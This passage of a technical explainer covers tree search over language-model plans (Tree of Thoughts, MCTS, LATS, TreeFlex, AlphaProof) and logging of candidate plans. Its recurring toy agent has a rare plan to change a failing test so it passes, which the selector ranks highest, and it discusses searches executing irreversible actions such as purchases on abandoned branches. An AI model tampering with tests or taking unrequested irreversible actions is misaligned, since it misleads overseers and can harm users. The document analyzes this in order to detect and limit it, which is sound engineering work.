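The first level produces k plans and each later level produces b × k, so if k is at least b,

plans generated and scored = k + (T − 1) × b × k

plans kept, over all levels = T × b

With k = 8, b = 5 and T = 3, the search generates and scores 88 partial plans and keeps 15. If it discarded none, it would generate 8 + 64 + 512 = 584. Discarding plans makes the work grow linearly with depth instead of exponentially, but the search never explores where the discarded plans would have led.

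With b = 1, the procedure is turn-level selection applied to text. The same limit holds for any beam width. If draws are independent, search can make a plan of T thoughts at most kᵀ times as likely as it would be in a single sample from the model. A wider beam only makes the plan more likely to survive pruning once the model has proposed it.

### A puzzle worked through

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24, using each number exactly once. Each step replaces two numbers with one, so every solution has three steps. In this example, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes three steps from each position, and the search keeps two. The ratings are invented.

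| Level | Position | Proposed step | Numbers left | Rating | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | yes |
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | maybe | yes |
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | no |
| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure | yes |
| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | impossible | no |
| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 4, 40 | impossible | no |
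| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | sure | yes |
| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 13, 15 | impossible | no |
| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | impossible | no |
| 3 | 4, 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | sure | yes |

The answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. Discarding 10, 13 and 13 at the first level was correct, because no combination of them makes 24. It also avoided checking up to 108 ways to finish from that position.

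After the second level, both places in the beam hold the same position, 4 and 6, reached by doing the same two subtractions in a different order, so the second place is wasted. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* addresses this kind of waste by discarding positions that contain nothing new. Its calculations suggest that a search could discard an average of 88.2% of Game of 24 positions.

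An ordinary program doesn't need to discard any positions in this game, because four numbers allow at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete calculations, and it can try them all. The game is useful for studying search because anyone can check which positions the model should have kept.

### GPT-4 in 2023

The original experiments used 100 fairly hard puzzles and GPT-4, then the leading model.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
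|---|---|
| One chain of written steps | 4% |
| Best of 100 chains, chosen by an oracle that knows which are correct | 49% |
| Tree, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree, b = 5 | 74% |

If every chain had a 4% chance of solving any given puzzle, 100 chains per puzzle would have solved 98% of the puzzles. They solved 49%, so GPT-4 almost never solved about half of the puzzles in one pass. Around 60% of the chains had already failed after their first step, often through a choice like 4 + 9. Tree search helped because it could reject such a step before building on it. Keeping five partial plans instead of one raised the success rate from 45% to 74%.

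Tree of Thoughts generated slightly less text per puzzle than sampling 100 chains did (about 5,500 tokens compared with 6,700), but it cost more ($0.74 compared with $0.47).

*Tree of Thoughts* also reports results with the weaker GPT-3.5 doing one or both jobs. With GPT-4 proposing steps and GPT-3.5 rating them, the search solved 64% of the puzzles. With GPT-3.5 proposing and GPT-4 rating, it solved 31%, and with GPT-3.5 doing both, 19%. In this game, the generator mattered more than the evaluator. In the Mid-Harness experiments, a stronger judge made a large difference because the small generator was already proposing good commands. An engineer can find out which case applies by checking whether the rejected candidates include good ones.

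### Crosswords without pruning or backtracking

"Tree of Thoughts" tested depth-first search on 20 small crosswords, each a five-by-five grid with ten clues. GPT-4 proposed words, and the search abandoned a partly filled grid if GPT-4 judged that any remaining clue had become impossible to answer. The search stopped after at most 100 steps and returned the most complete grid it had found.

| Version | Words correct | Crosswords solved |
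|---|---|---|
| One chain of written steps | 15.6% | 1% |
| Full search | 60% | 20% |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 5% |
| Without backtracking | 20% | 5% |
| Full search, with an oracle choosing the best grid | 67.5% | 35% |

Removing backtracking lowered word accuracy the most. The version without it could overwrite earlier words but had only 20 steps, so some of the drop may come from having fewer steps.

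Pruning helped on average but also removed correct answers. For example, one puzzle used "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 took for a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search reached the correct grid in four crosswords but returned it as its answer in only one. The full search could not solve three of those four within its 100 steps. With only 20 puzzles, each one changes the percentage solved by five points, so the solved column is a rough guide at best.

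### The same puzzles without a tree

Later models do much of this searching in their own written reasoning. In *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of Game of 24 puzzles without a tree, compared with 54% for OpenAI's o3 and 47% for DeepSeek R1. On the harder of the two puzzle sets, Gemini solved 65% and o3 solved 22%. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports 99.2% for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, using a method that selects one or more perspectives (1.13 on average) from which to reason about each puzzle. The two papers used different puzzles and prompts, which may explain why the older model did better.

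Harder puzzles left more room for improvement. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), the best model solved 27% of logic puzzles when asked directly. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning setting as with no reasoning, even though 35% of its requests at that setting failed before returning anything. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the search trees that models had written out while playing a game. Models that searched more won more often. When the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from medium to high, it also searched more and won more often. They treat this as causal evidence that search improves play. It is good evidence that extra reasoning improves play, but the model may also have used the extra tokens for more checking.

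External trees have improved too. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) solved 81% of its Game of 24 puzzles. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reached 100% by also working backwards from 24 and using an ordinary program to match the two halves. For puzzles of this size, though, it makes sense to test a current reasoning model without a tree first.

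### What one wrong score removes

If a tree search underrates a partial plan, it loses every plan that would have grown from it, including ones the model has not yet written, whereas best-of-n loses only the finished candidate it underrates.

Suppose the toy agent's test is wrong. If the agent reads more code (plan B), it will notice the mistake and then propose reporting it (plan D) 60% of the time. But the evaluator gives B a low score because reading changes nothing, and the search discards it. Plan D now has only its original 1.9% chance of appearing on each first draw. The log records the low score for reading code, but not that discarding B removed the agent's best route to an honest report.

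Such losses compound with depth, just as a selector's mistakes compound over turns. If only one path leads to a solution and the evaluator keeps it 90% of the time at each level, it will still be in the search after fifty levels only 0.5% of the time.

A wider beam protects against random errors by the evaluator but does less against consistent ones. If the evaluator overrates one partial plan and everything that follows from it, that plan's continuations can fill all five places at the next level. Monte Carlo tree search reduces this risk by counting visits and giving less-visited branches a bonus.

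Beam search can fail even when every score is exact. Moitra and colleagues consider scores that measure a partial plan's average final reward if the generator completes it. In one of their examples, the generator makes 20 choices, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Plans that start with 1 always earn 1/512. Plans that start with 0 earn 1 if their last ten choices are all 0 and nothing otherwise, so their average is 1/1,024. The search therefore scores a start of 0 half as highly as a start of 1, although only plans that start with 0 can earn the full reward. By the tenth step, even a beam of 512 plans contains only plans that start with 1. A method that sampled complete plans in proportion to their probability times their reward would earn the full reward a third of the time.

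Scores of this kind measure how well the generator would usually complete a partial plan, so a good plan that needs several unusual steps will score poorly until most of those steps are in place. The model's prior over text therefore affects which plans the search keeps as well as which ones the model proposes.

### Backtracking with an imperfect scorer

Small scoring errors can also accumulate when a program samples each step instead of always taking the best. In another of Moitra and colleagues' examples, the generator writes a, b and c at random, and a text is valid if it contains no c. Suppose the scorer overrates every partial text ending in a by 10%. If the program chooses each letter in proportion to the generator's probability times the score, it picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A text of 10,000 letters would then contain about 5,240 a's, instead of 5,000, plus or minus about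 50. Correct sampling would almost never produce such a text, even though the program chose each letter with nearly the right probability.

Their remedy, called VGB, treats writing as a random walk on the tree of partial texts. From any point, the walk can move forward to a continuation or back to the previous point, with these weights:

- forward to a continuation: the generator's probability for it × its score
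- back: the score of the current partial text

The walk also stays where it is half of the time, which the mathematical analysis requires.

To see how this corrects mistakes, suppose a partial plan scores 0.6 but its continuations average only 0.1. When the walk moves, it goes back with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. The low scores further on show that the high score was a mistake. If the plan instead scores 0.05 and its continuations average 0.2, the walk goes forward 80% of the time when it moves. It enters this underrated plan less often than it should, but it can still reach the plan unless the score is zero, whereas a beam search would have dropped it permanently.

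Moitra and colleagues prove that if every score is within a fixed factor of the true value and the final reward is exact, the completed texts can be made to follow the intended distribution as closely as desired. The number of steps in a walk grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A walk may stop at an unfinished text and have to be repeated, which raises the total to roughly the cube of the length, although a simple change brings it back to the square.

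The experiments were small. In one, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of test-case lengths better than step-by-step sampling, with an error of 70 compared with 92, but did no better on the types of object in the tests. In another, the model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", and a judge found VGB's sentences more coherent. Most of these gains required extra computation.

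### An agent that navigates its own tree

*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that lets the agent decide where to search. The scaffold saves intermediate states as nodes in a tree, and the model writes a short summary of each. The same model alternates between two roles. In Reflection, it reads the task and all the summaries, picks a node to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. In Execution, it receives only the history leading to that node and works until it saves a new node or proposes a solution. The model then returns to Reflection, where it accepts the solution or resumes the search from any node. For coding tasks, each node also stores a copy of the repository, so resuming it restores the files.

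TreeFlex does not score nodes or visit them in a fixed order. It can return to a branch that looked poor if later evidence makes it relevant, but the decision to return depends on a summary that may omit the important detail.

Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on research questions that require evidence from several documents. TreeFlex answered 48.8% correctly, compared with 41.5% for an ordinary ReAct agent that was also trained and 42.8% for FoldAgent, which hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only their reports. The gap between TreeFlex and ReAct was widest on questions of medium difficulty, which a separate ReAct agent had answered correctly in one to six of eight attempts. TreeFlex scored 42.0% on these and ReAct scored 28.5%. On questions that the separate agent had failed all eight times, TreeFlex scored 13.4% and ReAct scored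 3.9%.

TreeFlex used 30 searches and document reads per attempt, compared with about five for ReAct, but this extra computation explains only part of its advantage. Majority voting among five ReAct attempts used 27 searches and reads and still scored lower than TreeFlex, at 44.0%. A ReAct agent with nearly eight times the context limit, and so more room for its history, also scored lower, at 42.7%.

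After training, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 54.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with TreeFlex and 43.3% with FoldAgent. TreeFlex took 29 minutes per attempt, and FoldAgent took six. Before training, the model solved 51.1% with TreeFlex and 31.7% with FoldAgent, but a rewritten prompt raised FoldAgent to 49.5%, so most of that initial gap came from the prompt.

Returning to old branches probably does not explain the gains. Training raised TreeFlex's success on coding tasks while the share of attempts that returned to an earlier node fell from 43% to 12%. On the research questions, versions trained with different settings branched at very different rates but ended with similar accuracy. The benefit may come largely from working with a short, relevant history and reviewing each solution before submitting it, but Li and colleagues did not test those features separately.

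### Searching for Lean proofs

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) compared tree search with a strong plain loop. GPT-5.4 was given 423 specifications in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For each one, it had to write a program and prove that the program met the specification, using at most 50 model calls.

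| Design | Specifications solved |
|---|---|
| Plain agent loop | 95.0% |
| Tree of partial proofs | 67.8% |
| Tree of agent histories, first version | 81.8% |
| Tree of agent histories, final version | 88.2% |

In the tree of partial proofs, a parent agent suggested several strategies and assigned each to a subagent, which had up to five turns. The parent could then adopt a partial proof as the new starting point. Each new subagent received that proof and the parent's advice, but not the library searches and error messages from earlier turns, so the subagents repeated much of the work. In the first round, they made 11.5 library searches per submitted proof, compared with 5.3 for the plain loop in its first ten turns.

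Yao then changed the tree to store the subagents' full histories instead of partial proofs. In the final version, a subagent trying a new strategy could start from an earlier subagent's history instead of an empty one, which cut its searches per submission from 8.1 to 3.8. Saving a partial plan without the evidence that led to it may therefore work poorly.

Lean's checker never accepts an invalid proof, so inaccurate scoring of finished proofs can't explain why the trees lost. Yao attributes the losses to the parent's decisions, each of which interrupts a line of work that the plain loop would have continued. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini also gained nothing overall from the final tree, solving 54.8% with it and 57.0% with the plain loop.

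The number of calls also affected which design looked better. On the 62 hardest specifications, the final tree was slightly ahead of the plain loop after 20 calls, at 35.5% compared with 32.3%. By 30 calls, the plain loop was ahead, at 67.7% compared with 51.6%.

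## Monte Carlo tree search over a model's proposals

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps every branch it has created and uses the results so far to decide which one to extend next. It can therefore return to a branch that looked poor at first, whereas a breadth-first search discards a partial plan as soon as its score is too low. Rémi Coulom introduced the method for programs that play Go, and it later became a core part of AlphaGo. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that the version used with language models looks for a good sequence of actions without modeling an opponent.

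### One round of search

Each node of the tree is a situation, and each branch leading from it is an action. The program repeats four phases until it runs out of time or money:

1. *Selection.* Start at the root and choose one child after another until reaching a node that has no children yet.
2. *Expansion.* Add one or more children to that node, each for a possible next action.
3. *Simulation.* Continue from a new child to the end of the task, usually with quick and rough choices, and score the result.
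4. *Backpropagation.* Go back up the path, add one visit to each node, and include the new score in its average.

The program then picks a plan from the tree, for example by taking the most visited action at each step. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, skips the simulation and uses a neural network to estimate how good the new position is.

### Two rules for choosing a child

The selection rule has to divide effort between children that have done well and children that the search has hardly tried. The most common rule, UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), gives each child the score

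Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the child's average result, n its number of visits, N the number of visits to its parent, and c a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for children with fewer visits. A child with no visits has an unlimited bonus, so the search tries every child at least once.

AlphaZero's rule also uses a *prior* P, the probability that a neural network gives to the move before any search:

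Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Suppose a parent has ten visits and three children, and c is 1.

| Child | Average result | Visits | Prior | UCB score | Prior-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.38 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.72 | 0.36 |

UCB selects child 3 because a single bad result is weak evidence against it, but the prior-weighted rule selects child 1 because child 3 has a low prior as well as a bad result.

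Under UCB, if the next simulation from child 3 scores 0, the child's average falls to 0.1 and its UCB score to 1.20, so the search selects child 2, whose score is now 1.39. If the simulation scores 1, child 3's average rises to 0.6, and the search selects it again.

### The exploration bonus reaches only what the model wrote

In a board game, expansion can add every legal move, and with enough time UCB will try them all. A language model has too many possible actions to list, so expansion samples them instead. *GLIDE* (2026) describes this step as drawing a new token or reasoning step from the model and adding the resulting state to the tree.

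The exploration bonus applies only to a node's children, which are the actions the generator has proposed there. Suppose the scaffold draws five actions at the root of the toy agent's tree and never draws there again. There is a 34% chance that they include plan C (rewrite the module), a 9.1% chance that they include D (report that the test is wrong) and a 0.5% chance that they include E (change the test). If D is missing, further rounds will make the estimates for the existing plans more precise, but they won't add D as a first step, however many are run.

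The search also draws actions at other nodes. If it expands 200 nodes with five draws each, and every draw has the usual 0.1% chance of producing E, then E has a 63% chance of entering the tree. In practice, E's probability would vary between nodes, perhaps rising after several failed fixes and falling once the bug is gone. Some actions are also useful at only one point. For example, making a backup before the first edit has to be among the actions drawn at the root.

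A search of this size therefore gives a rare action such as E far more chances to be sampled than a single choice among eight candidates, which would include E 0.8% of the time. If the score is whether the tests pass, every simulation that follows E can score 1, and the selection rule will keep choosing E.

Under the prior-weighted rule, a rare plan may go untried for a long time even after it has entered the tree. Suppose E is a child of the root with a prior of 0.001 and a starting value of zero, while plan A (fix the bug) averages 0.6. With c = 1, the search won't try E until the root has about 360,000 visits, whereas UCB would try it almost immediately. The search counts the generator's probabilities twice, once when drawing the children and again when choosing among them. A designer can avoid this by giving all the sampled children equal priors.

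### Adding children later

The simplest remedy for a missing plan is to keep sampling at nodes that the search has already expanded. *Progressive widening* does this on a schedule. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions such as steering angles, allows a node with n visits to have

m = c × n^κ

children. With κ below 1, the number of children grows more slowly than the number of visits, so promising nodes gradually get more options and the search still has time to examine them. Without such a limit, according to *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017), large or continuous spaces produce very shallow trees, because the search keeps adding new nodes instead of returning to old ones.

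The table compares a fixed limit of five draws at the toy agent's root with widening at c = 1 and κ = 0.5. It assumes that each permitted child takes one draw and that the scaffold keeps duplicates.

| Visits to the root | Draws with widening | Chance of E at the root, with widening | Chance of E at the root, five draws only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
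| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 0.5% |

Widening removes the permanent barrier, but a rare plan may still take far more visits than an agent can make. *VisInteract* (2026), which describes an agent that turns questions about data into charts, tries to avoid spending draws on repeated proposals. The agent can write database queries, plotting code or questions to the user. Its prompt includes a description of the node's existing children and an instruction to propose something new, and the program discards any proposal that matches one of them. It compares queries and questions by their full text, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces, but compares plotting code by only its opening characters. It can therefore keep a question that rewords an existing one and discard plotting code that differs from an existing program only near the end. *VisInteract* also sets a hard cap on the number of children,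 which restores the barrier at a larger number of children.

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) presents AB-MCTS, a method that uses the results so far to decide when to sample again. Each node holds a complete answer, such as a program. Expanding the root writes an answer from scratch, and expanding any other node revises that node's answer using its test results. Every node has an extra option, called GEN, to generate another child there.

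At each node, the program estimates a range of likely scores for GEN and for each existing branch. It draws one score at random from each range and follows the option with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. GEN usually has a wide range, so the program chooses it fairly often even when an existing branch has a higher average.

This handles ordinary variation well, but it doesn't help find rare plans. The range for GEN comes from scores already collected. If 999 draws in 1,000 are mediocre, GEN will look mediocre too, and nothing in the scores indicates that the remaining draw would be excellent.

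On programming-contest problems, Misaki and colleagues compared AB-MCTS with repeated sampling and with a standard search that adds five children at each expansion. With GPT-4o and 128 model calls per problem, all versions of AB-MCTS solved more problems than either alternative. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods were about equal up to 64 calls, and AB-MCTS solved more with larger numbers of calls, up to 512. On three machine-learning competitions, one version of AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling every time, while another did slightly worse than repeated sampling on one. An agent limited to a few dozen calls would probably gain little from AB-MCTS.

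The length of each step also matters. *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses MCTS while training a model on mathematics, reports that longer steps made the search less likely to find correct solutions. It gives each node 256 tokens of reasoning and allows 16,384 tokens in total, or about 64 steps. With 1,024 tokens per node, the model could try something else at only 16 points.

### RAP: searching inside the model's predictions

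*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP ("Reasoning via Planning"), an early and influential use of MCTS with language models. The same model proposes actions and predicts the state that each action would lead to. The search uses only these predicted states and does not interact with a real environment.

The main test was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a player rearranges stacked blocks one move at a time. The model was LLaMA-33B. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, grouped by the minimum number of moves needed.

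| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one written plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one written plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

With 20 rounds of search, a much weaker model matched or beat GPT-4 in every group. But in Blocksworld, a program listed the valid moves, so the model did not have to generate them. As in a board game, the exploration bonus could lead the search to any legal move. The score also included the number of goal conditions each predicted position met.

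School mathematics problems have no such list of moves, so the model itself proposed the next sub-question. RAP's advantage over simpler methods was much smaller here. It solved 48.6% of problems with ten rounds, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote among ten ordinary solutions. Combining the answers from several rounds raised RAP's score to 51.6%. The two tasks differ in many ways, so this isn't a clean test of listing moves against sampling them, but the smaller advantage is what one would expect if much of the gain in Blocksworld came from having every move in the tree.

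In Blocksworld, part of an action's reward was the probability the model assigned to it. Hao and colleagues describe this probability as the model's instinct, and found it essential for these puzzles but not very helpful in mathematics. They also found it less reliable when the goal was many moves away, which is when a planner most needs guidance.

### LATS: searching by acting

Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, executes the proposed actions instead of predicting their results. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, built it around the ReAct loop. At each expansion, the model samples five actions, and the environment executes each one and returns an observation. The model then scores the new nodes, and the search continues from the most promising one until the attempt ends. After a failed attempt, the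 model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which later prompts include.

A node's starting value combines two numbers:

V = λ × (the model's score) + (1 − λ) × (self-consistency)

Self-consistency is higher for actions that the model samples repeatedly, which can count against a good but unusual plan. Suppose the toy agent's five draws are A, A, A, B and D, self-consistency is each action's share of the draws, and the model scores D at 0.9 and A at 0.7. With λ = 0.5, the setting for question answering, A gets 0.65 and D gets 0.55. With λ = 0.8, the setting for programming and shopping, A gets 0.68 and D gets 0.76.

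The first results were on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. With GPT-3.5, ReAct answered 32% correctly and LATS 63%. However, the environment told the agent whether each submitted answer was right, and LATS could make up to 50 attempts, so the 63% is closer to pass@50 than to the accuracy a user would see. Giving ReAct repeated attempts makes the comparison fairer, but the best of 250 attempts still reached only 42%.

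The evaluator accounted for much of this. LATS fell from 63% to 37% when Zhou and colleagues removed the model's scoring of nodes, and to 58% when they removed the reflections instead.

In WebShop, the simulated online shop, LATS raised the average score from 53.8 to 75.9 and the success rate from 28% to 38%. The best of 30 ReAct attempts scored 59.1 and succeeded 32% of the time. The test used only 50 shopping instructions, so the difference between 32% and 38% is three purchases. The improvement in average score, which includes partial credit, is therefore the firmer result.

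With GPT-4, LATS also solved 92.7% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. Reflexion, an earlier method that revises one solution at a time, solved 91.0%, or about three problems fewer than LATS, so tree search added little over Reflexion on these problems.

Liu and colleagues describe an agent by Koh and colleagues that applies tree search to real web pages. It uses A*, a classical search algorithm that always continues from the point with the lowest estimated total cost. A model that can read both text and images proposes actions on each page and rates how promising the results look. A* lacks the visit counts and exploration bonus of MCTS, but it too can only continue from pages that the model's proposals have led to.

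### Why DeepSeek abandoned tree search and AlphaProof did not

MCTS made AlphaZero stronger by improving its moves during a game and by producing better games to train on. DeepSeek tried to repeat this with a language model, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model of that name, lists the attempt as unsuccessful.

The researchers prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged steps, searched over those steps using a trained value model, and trained both models further on the answers they found. When they scaled this up, the space of possible texts was far larger than in chess, so they limited how far each node could be extended, which could trap the search in a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best. They also struggled to train a value model to judge individual steps, and a poor one misdirected every stage of the search.

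The toy agent shows how a limit on the number of draws could produce such a trap. If five draws at the root contain only A and B, the search finds the best way to continue from A or B, and the model is then trained on it. The next round of training makes A and B more likely and the missing plans even rarer.

DeepSeek reports that MCTS can improve a finished model's answers when a trained value model guides the search, but that it failed to make the model itself better through its own searches. DeepSeek also suggests that MCTS could complement R1's long reasoning, although the figure it gives is for majority voting, which raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7% on competition mathematics problems.

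*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero-style system for writing formal proofs in Lean. At each node, a 3-billion-parameter network proposes several *tactics*, short commands that move a proof forward, and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. Lean executes each tactic and returns the exact new state. AlphaProof also widens the search along important paths by sampling more tactics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it proved three of the five non-geometry problems.

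Lean removes some of the difficulties that DeepSeek describes. It rejects invalid steps immediately and checks finished proofs with certainty, so the value network learns from reliable results. The steps are also short commands with a definite effect instead of passages of free text. These features plausibly explain the different outcomes, but nobody has tested this by changing one at a time.

AlphaProof's results also show how much a search depends on its generator. Increasing the search from two minutes to twelve hours of processor time per problem raised the share solved by more than ten percentage points on two hard benchmarks. Training the network on variations of each problem added another 15 points but took much more computation, up to hundreds of processor-days per problem. The final network from the main training solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations,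 a level that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search.

Researchers are still trying to control the size of the tree. With five children per node, a full tree has nearly ten million nodes at depth ten. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) proposes limiting the number of nodes at each level, as beam search does, while allowing the search to return to earlier nodes.

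### Getting back to an earlier state

MCTS moves between branches, so it needs a way to return to earlier states. A chess program does this by setting up the old position. *Task-Aware LLM Council with Adaptive Decision Pathways for Decision Support* (2026) notes that conventional MCTS requires a model of the environment that can be reset, while language environments represent the state as a history of interactions. Zhou and colleagues similarly note that in many language tasks, LATS can return to any step by pasting the earlier text back into the prompt.

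Restoring the prompt is enough when the text is the entire state, as in a mathematics problem. For an agent with a command line, it doesn't undo changes to the computer. Suppose the toy agent tries plan E in one branch, and the scaffold then restores the old prompt to try plan A. The test that plan E changed is still on the disk, so plan A passes even if its fix is wrong, and its score is unreliable.

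Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS needs an environment that can go back, and that some environments can't. A designer has three main options.

| Method | How the search returns | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Loads a saved copy of the environment | Making and storing a copy at each node | Undoes only what is inside the copy |
| Replay | Starts afresh and repeats the actions on the path | Every return repeats the whole path | May reach a different state, and repeats any outside effects |
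| Simulation | Predicts results without executing anything | A model call for each predicted step | The predictions may be wrong |

Snapshots are the best choice when the agent works in a container that the designer controls. They are less reliable when programs are running in the background, as Zainullina and colleagues found with coding agents. Companies also rarely let a customer's agent take snapshots of their websites.

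Replay needs no special access, but the number of repeated actions grows with depth. If a search returns 200 times to nodes ten steps deep, it must repeat 2,000 actions. Replay also relies on getting the same result each time. *PlanU* (2025) points out that standard MCTS assumes an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. If each repeated step has a 99% chance of leading to the same state as before, a ten-step replay reaches the intended state about 90% of the time, and a fifty-step replay about 61%. On a live website, prices, stock and search results may change between visits. The scaffold should at least compare the replayed page with the stored one before continuing.

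If every command's output includes the current time, a search that treats each distinct text as a new state will never visit the same state twice, even though the difference is irrelevant. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* describes a remedy called double progressive widening, which limits the number of new results per action as well as the number of new actions. For text, it may be simpler to remove details such as times before comparing states.

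Simulation is the only one of the three that avoids side effects altogether. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, recommends it for autonomous agents because their actions can make irreversible changes. The value of simulation depends on the accuracy of its predictions, which is much lower in open-ended environments than in simple text worlds. Zhou and colleagues add that calling a real tool is usually cheaper than having a language model predict the tool's output.

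A scaffold can limit the damage from wrong predictions by searching in simulation, executing only the first action of the best plan, and then searching again from the real state that results. AlphaZero-style programs work this way.

### Rejected plans with real effects

Like trajectory-level selection, a search such as LATS executes candidates in order to judge them, so rejection comes too late to prevent their effects.

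In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an attempt ends when the agent clicks "Buy", and the search receives a score for the choice only after that click. LATS ran up to 30 attempts for each instruction. On a real site, the same search could order dozens of products before finding the right one, and deleting a branch from the tree would not cancel an order.

Likewise, if the toy agent's search makes 1,000 draws and executes each one, the agent changes the test at least once in 63% of searches. A selector that always ranked E last would keep it out of the final plan but wouldn't lower that figure. Changing the test does no harm in a disposable container. If the action were deleting a customer's records, the search would be much more dangerous than an ordinary loop, even though its final plans might look safer.

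An engineer reviewing such an agent should therefore examine every action it executed during the search, including those on abandoned branches, and not just the few selected for the final plan.

The scaffold can also limit free search to actions that only read information or that a snapshot can undo. When the generator proposes any other action, such as a purchase or an email, the search stops that branch and scores the proposal without executing it. The shopping agent could then compare many products and click "Buy" once, at the end. It would lose the feedback that LATS received from completed purchases and would have to rely on a judge or a prediction. A web agent can't always tell from a button's label whether clicking it will commit the user to something, so the scaffold should treat any action of uncertain effect as irreversible.

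## Measuring which plans an agent generates, scores and executes

An ordinary execution log contains only the actions an agent took, so it leaves out the plans the generator proposed and the selector rejected. Saving the rejected plans takes little extra work because the scaffold already has them in memory.

### What to record

For each turn, the scaffold should save:

- the task, the turn number and the exact prompt
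- the model version and sampling settings
- every raw reply, including malformed and duplicate ones
- the action that the parser extracted from each reply
- each candidate's score, and the order in which the judge received the candidates
- the selected candidate, the executed action and its result

The log should save the model's replies before any filter runs, because removing duplicates hides how often the model generated each plan. It should have separate entries for the selected candidate and the executed action, because a permission check may run between selection and execution. For a tree search, the log should also record each candidate's parent and every action the agent executed on a branch it later abandoned.

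The next step is to group the candidates by effect instead of wording. An agent can change a test with a text editor, a `sed` command or a short Python script, and counting these separately would split one kind of plan into three. The same command can also have different effects, since what `python fix.py` does depends on the contents of the file. The most reliable method is to run each candidate in a disposable copy of the environment and compare the files before and after. If that is too slow, a language model can label the candidates by effect while a person checks a random sample, including candidates labelled harmless. A candidate may need several labels, since one command can both fix the program and change the test.

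Suppose the toy agent draws eight candidates per turn, and its selector ranks the plans E, A, C, B, D, as in the earlier best-of-n example. The scaffold refuses to change tests and executes the next-best candidate instead. The expected results are:

| Plan | Share of all candidates | Turns with at least one | Turns where it scores highest | Turns where the agent executes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
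| A: fix the bug | 60% | 99.9% | 99.14% | 99.93% |
| B: read more code | 30% | 94.2% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| C: rewrite the module | 8% | 48.7% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| D: report that the test is wrong | 1.9% | 14.2% | about 0 | about 0 |
| E: change the test | 0.1% | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0 |

In the last column, the agent appears to fix bugs and do almost nothing else. The other columns show that the selector ranks E first whenever it appears, so only the permission check keeps the agent from changing tests. The generator also proposes reporting a wrong test on about one turn in seven, but the selector almost never picks that plan. An engineer who wants more such reports should therefore start with the selector.

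### Comparing the selector with a random pick

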